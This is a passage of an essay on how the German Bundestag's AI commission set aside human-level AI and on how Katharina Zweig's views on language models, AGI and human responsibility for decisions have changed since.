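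The group was reluctant to recommend compulsory labels for bots because nobody could identify bots reliably, so labels might create a false sense of security. This objection is stronger today because language models can imitate the irony and sensible comments on the day's news by which Gallwitz recognised humans. Platforms have other clues, such as IP addresses and the phone numbers behind accounts, but outside researchers can use them only if the platforms grant access.

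## What did the commission say about human-level AI, and what has Zweig said since?

The commission wrote in chapter 1.4 of its cover report that no existing system came close to human abilities and that researchers disagreed about how close machines could ever come. It considered human-level AI very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on weak AI that people already used or could realistically expect within a few years. Schröder and Röspel reproduce the passage.

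The distinction between weak and strong AI dates from the 1980s, according to a guide by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts. Weak AI performs particular tasks, while strong AI would reproduce or simulate human intelligence in full. Many people now speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, but they mean very different things by it. The network says this ambiguity inflates expectations and distorts public debate.

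### Reasons for the restriction

The commission gave the forecast as its reason, and its mandate supported the same conclusion. It had to make concrete proposals to politicians. Its members could ask who used an upload filter or a welfare office's scoring software, how often it went wrong and which laws applied, but nobody could answer those questions about a machine that didn't exist. Zweig's risk matrix has the same limit, since it can't grade a system before the system has a use.

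For a body with two years and 38 members, this was a defensible choice in 2020. But the forecast was vague. The commission didn't say how many years "medium term" meant, and in this passage it named no development that would make it reconsider. A low probability also doesn't justify dismissing a danger if the possible harm is very large.

The restriction also left a gap between the two categories. A system that can do many tasks but doesn't equal humans in all of them is neither weak AI in the narrow sense nor strong AI. OpenAI released such a system, ChatGPT, in November 2022, two years after the final report. Rules based on how a system is used still apply when an authority or employer uses a chatbot for a particular purpose. They are less useful for regulating the company that develops the underlying model, because it can't foresee every use, and the EU eventually wrote separate rules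 for general-purpose AI.

German debate has since moved towards human-level AI, the subject the commission set aside. In July 2026, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, called preparing for AGI a national priority (Bitkom, 2026). It defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Bitkom conceded that any forecast of AGI's arrival is very uncertain, but argued that the question is important enough for policy to justify a systematic look at the evidence.

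### The two fears of 2018

Zweig began her September 2018 slides with Schäuble's speech at the commission's first meeting. He had said that many people regarded AI as a new magic formula of technical progress, and that it would write poetry, reward and punish. Zweig turned this into two fears that rhyme in German: *Sie wird richten* (it will judge) and *Sie wird dichten* (it will write poetry or fiction).

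She then asked what AI was. The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had defined it as methods for transferring human decisions, assessments and actions to machines, and Zweig remarked that this covered quite a lot. Her diagram of "AI" in public debate included data, digitalisation, algorithms, machine learning, expert systems and superintelligence. She left superintelligence out of the next version and went on to her own research subject, learning systems that make decisions about people. So she very probably listed superintelligence to show how vague the word "AI" had become, not because she expected it soon.

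One of her examples shows how modest she thought machine "learning" was. In wage data from Seattle, 44% of all employees were women, but among those who earned less than $25 an hour the share was 55%. Someone guessing the sex of a new employee should therefore guess "man", but switch to "woman" if the wage is below $25. The second guess is better than chance but still wrong 45% of the time. A computer can find such a rule by counting, without any idea of what a woman, a man or a wage is.

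Zweig discussed only the fear of judging in detail. She mentioned the fear of writing again in her summary, but gave no example of a machine that writes.

Zweig had similar priorities in *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no tact"), the book she published while the commission was at work (Zweig, 2019). It has a chapter on strong AI near the end, but its main subject is again the use of machines to judge people. She proposed a filter, the "algoscope", to pick out the software that society needs to control. It selects systems that decide about people, about resources that affect people, or about people's chances of taking part in society. A machine that removes faulty screws from a production line doesn't qualify. Zweig thought that most translation or image recognition programs didn't either, unless they were part of something like a self-driving car.

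Chatbots complicate this filter because the same program can translate a holiday letter and rank job applicants. The filter still works, but people now have to apply it to each use rather than once to each program.

### Her view of language models

Zweig appears to have published no retrospective on the commission, so her views on advising politicians, the pace of the work and its effect are unknown. Her later writing is mostly about machines that write, the fear she had left aside in 2018.

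During the winter holidays of 2022, Zweig and her daughter asked ChatGPT for a thank-you letter to a family friend. The draft was polite but used the formal *Sie*, so Zweig asked for the informal *du*. In German this means replacing every pronoun and changing the verbs, and she doubted that the program could do it, but it made no mistakes. In *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does AI know that it knows nothing?"), Zweig (2025) admits that hardly any conclusion seemed possible except that the machine had understood her.

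She nevertheless rejects that conclusion in its full sense. She thinks language models have only parts of the abilities that companies advertise, such as understanding, summarising, comparing and judging, and none of them completely and in the human sense. But she considers most of what they do "not extremely far away" from the human activity. She therefore puts a tilde, the scientific sign for "approximately", in front of such verbs, so that a computer ~understands a request and ~summarises a text. She also prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" when a model invents facts, because a hallucination is a disorder of perception, while a patient who confabulates makes up an answer and believes it.

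The commission had similarly warned in its ethics chapter that words such as "learning", "judging" and "acting" should not raise the same expectations of AI as they do of humans. It considered careful language part of the ethics of AI.

Zweig places herself between a smaller camp that regards language models as "stochastic parrots" repeating statistical patterns and a larger one that sees the first signs of thought in them. She counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who expect superhuman machines soon, and adds that he has his own interests. She also discusses the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. She comments that people have considered AI dangerous for decades, and that this has more to do with people than with the systems.

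That may explain why the fear is so old, but it doesn't show that the fear is wrong. People could have had good reasons to fear intelligent machines in 2023 even if the reasons people had in the 1950s were poor.

Her definition of AGI also makes it sound more remote than Bitkom's. She describes AGI as a machine that can solve every task a human can, and mentions the conjecture that it would need consciousness. Bitkom defines AGI by performance alone, so a machine could qualify even if nobody knew whether it was conscious.

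Zweig strongly advises against giving a credit card number to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a whole trip to Iceland. She argues that an agent would have to understand its user and think about the task before anyone could trust it to take the right steps. Her caution is sensible if the card has no limit, but a mistake costs little if the card has a low limit and the hotel gives refunds. Users can also base their trust on how often an agent has booked correctly before, rather than on whether it understands them.

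### Intelligence and ability

Zweig said more bluntly in a 2026 podcast on hiring that we read intelligence into the machine although it has none, according to SAATKORN's *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*. This is a claim about what goes on inside a machine, and no test result can settle it. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding or experience can accept every success of a language model and still deny that it is intelligent.

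Zweig describes how people keep changing what counts as AI. They no longer use the term for pocket calculators or chess computers, although chess computers have been better than the world champion since 1997. Once a machine masters a task, the task begins to look mechanical. This is a reason to be wary of both sides, since people may see intelligence where there is none, but may also refuse to call anything a machine has learned to do intelligent.

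At a public lecture in November 2025, Zweig argued against the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs", according to TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*. Part of her argument was that machines lack intelligence comparable to humans' and cannot adapt to changing situations.

The point about adaptation is partly true, because a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. But as a general claim about machines it was out of date, because a model can still use new information it receives during a task. By late 2026, agents often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, which required them to react to errors and unexpected results.

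Her reassurance doesn't follow from a lack of human-like intelligence either. Lethal autonomous weapons, which she included in her chart of risky systems in 2018, can kill people without it. A machine can also replace an employee without it, if it does the work well and cheaply enough.

Mathematics is a harder test of ability. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. On 26 October OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

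The models could not have repeated this proof from their training data, because nobody had written it before. Zweig's tilde is useful in "~summarises", because a text can look like a good summary and leave out the main point, but it doesn't fit a proof that passes every check. Six years after the final report, the commission's statement that no system came near human abilities no longer held for this kind of work.

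Zweig's best reply is in her 2019 book. Suppose software assigns children to schools so that their journeys are short. Somebody must first decide whether to keep the average journey short or to limit how far any child travels. Zweig points out that the computer can look for the best solution only after people have made this choice and turned it into something measurable. Mathematicians already agree on what counts as a valid proof, but employers disagree about what makes a good applicant and rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a machine can make good value judgments.

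This reply defends the part of her position that matters most for her research. According to the English notes to the SAATKORN episode, machines are worst at value judgments, while the German notes call machines suitable for them only to a very limited extent. The German wording is easier to defend, because if there is no agreed standard for a good hiring decision, it is also hard to show that a machine decides worse than the average recruiter, who may be tired or prejudiced.

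The two versions differ in the same way on the future of the technology. In the English version, Zweig is convinced that the hype about language models will collapse and that this would endanger more valuable kinds of AI, while in the German version the hype might not last. Either way, she is forecasting money and expectations, and the technology could keep improving even if investors lose a lot of money on it.

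### Who answers for a decision

The main message of the SAATKORN episode is that AI can support a process but humans remain responsible, and that the real danger is people's willingness to hand over responsibility for complex decisions. The commission took the same position in 2020, writing in its ethics chapter that machines can do more and more without becoming more responsible, because only a human can bear responsibility. Schröder said the report had met his union's demand that nobody may misuse AI to conceal human responsibility.

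This argument doesn't depend on how capable machines are. An applicant who suffers discrimination needs someone who is obliged to explain the decision, correct it and perhaps pay compensation. A program can't do any of this on its own account, even if its judgments are usually excellent.

Zweig calls the path from collecting data to using a finished system a "long chain of responsibilities". So many people make choices along the way that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for a bad result. An employer, for example, can blame the developer, who can blame the data.

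More capable systems make this harder. A recruiter will overrule a program that makes obvious, silly mistakes without much fear, but overruling one that is usually right takes courage, and the recruiter will have less and less practice in judging applicants alone. An employer could reduce the problem by naming one person for each system who has the time to examine individual cases and the authority to reject the program's advice. That person would also need to decide some cases before seeing the program's recommendation, so that others could check whether their judgment was still independent.
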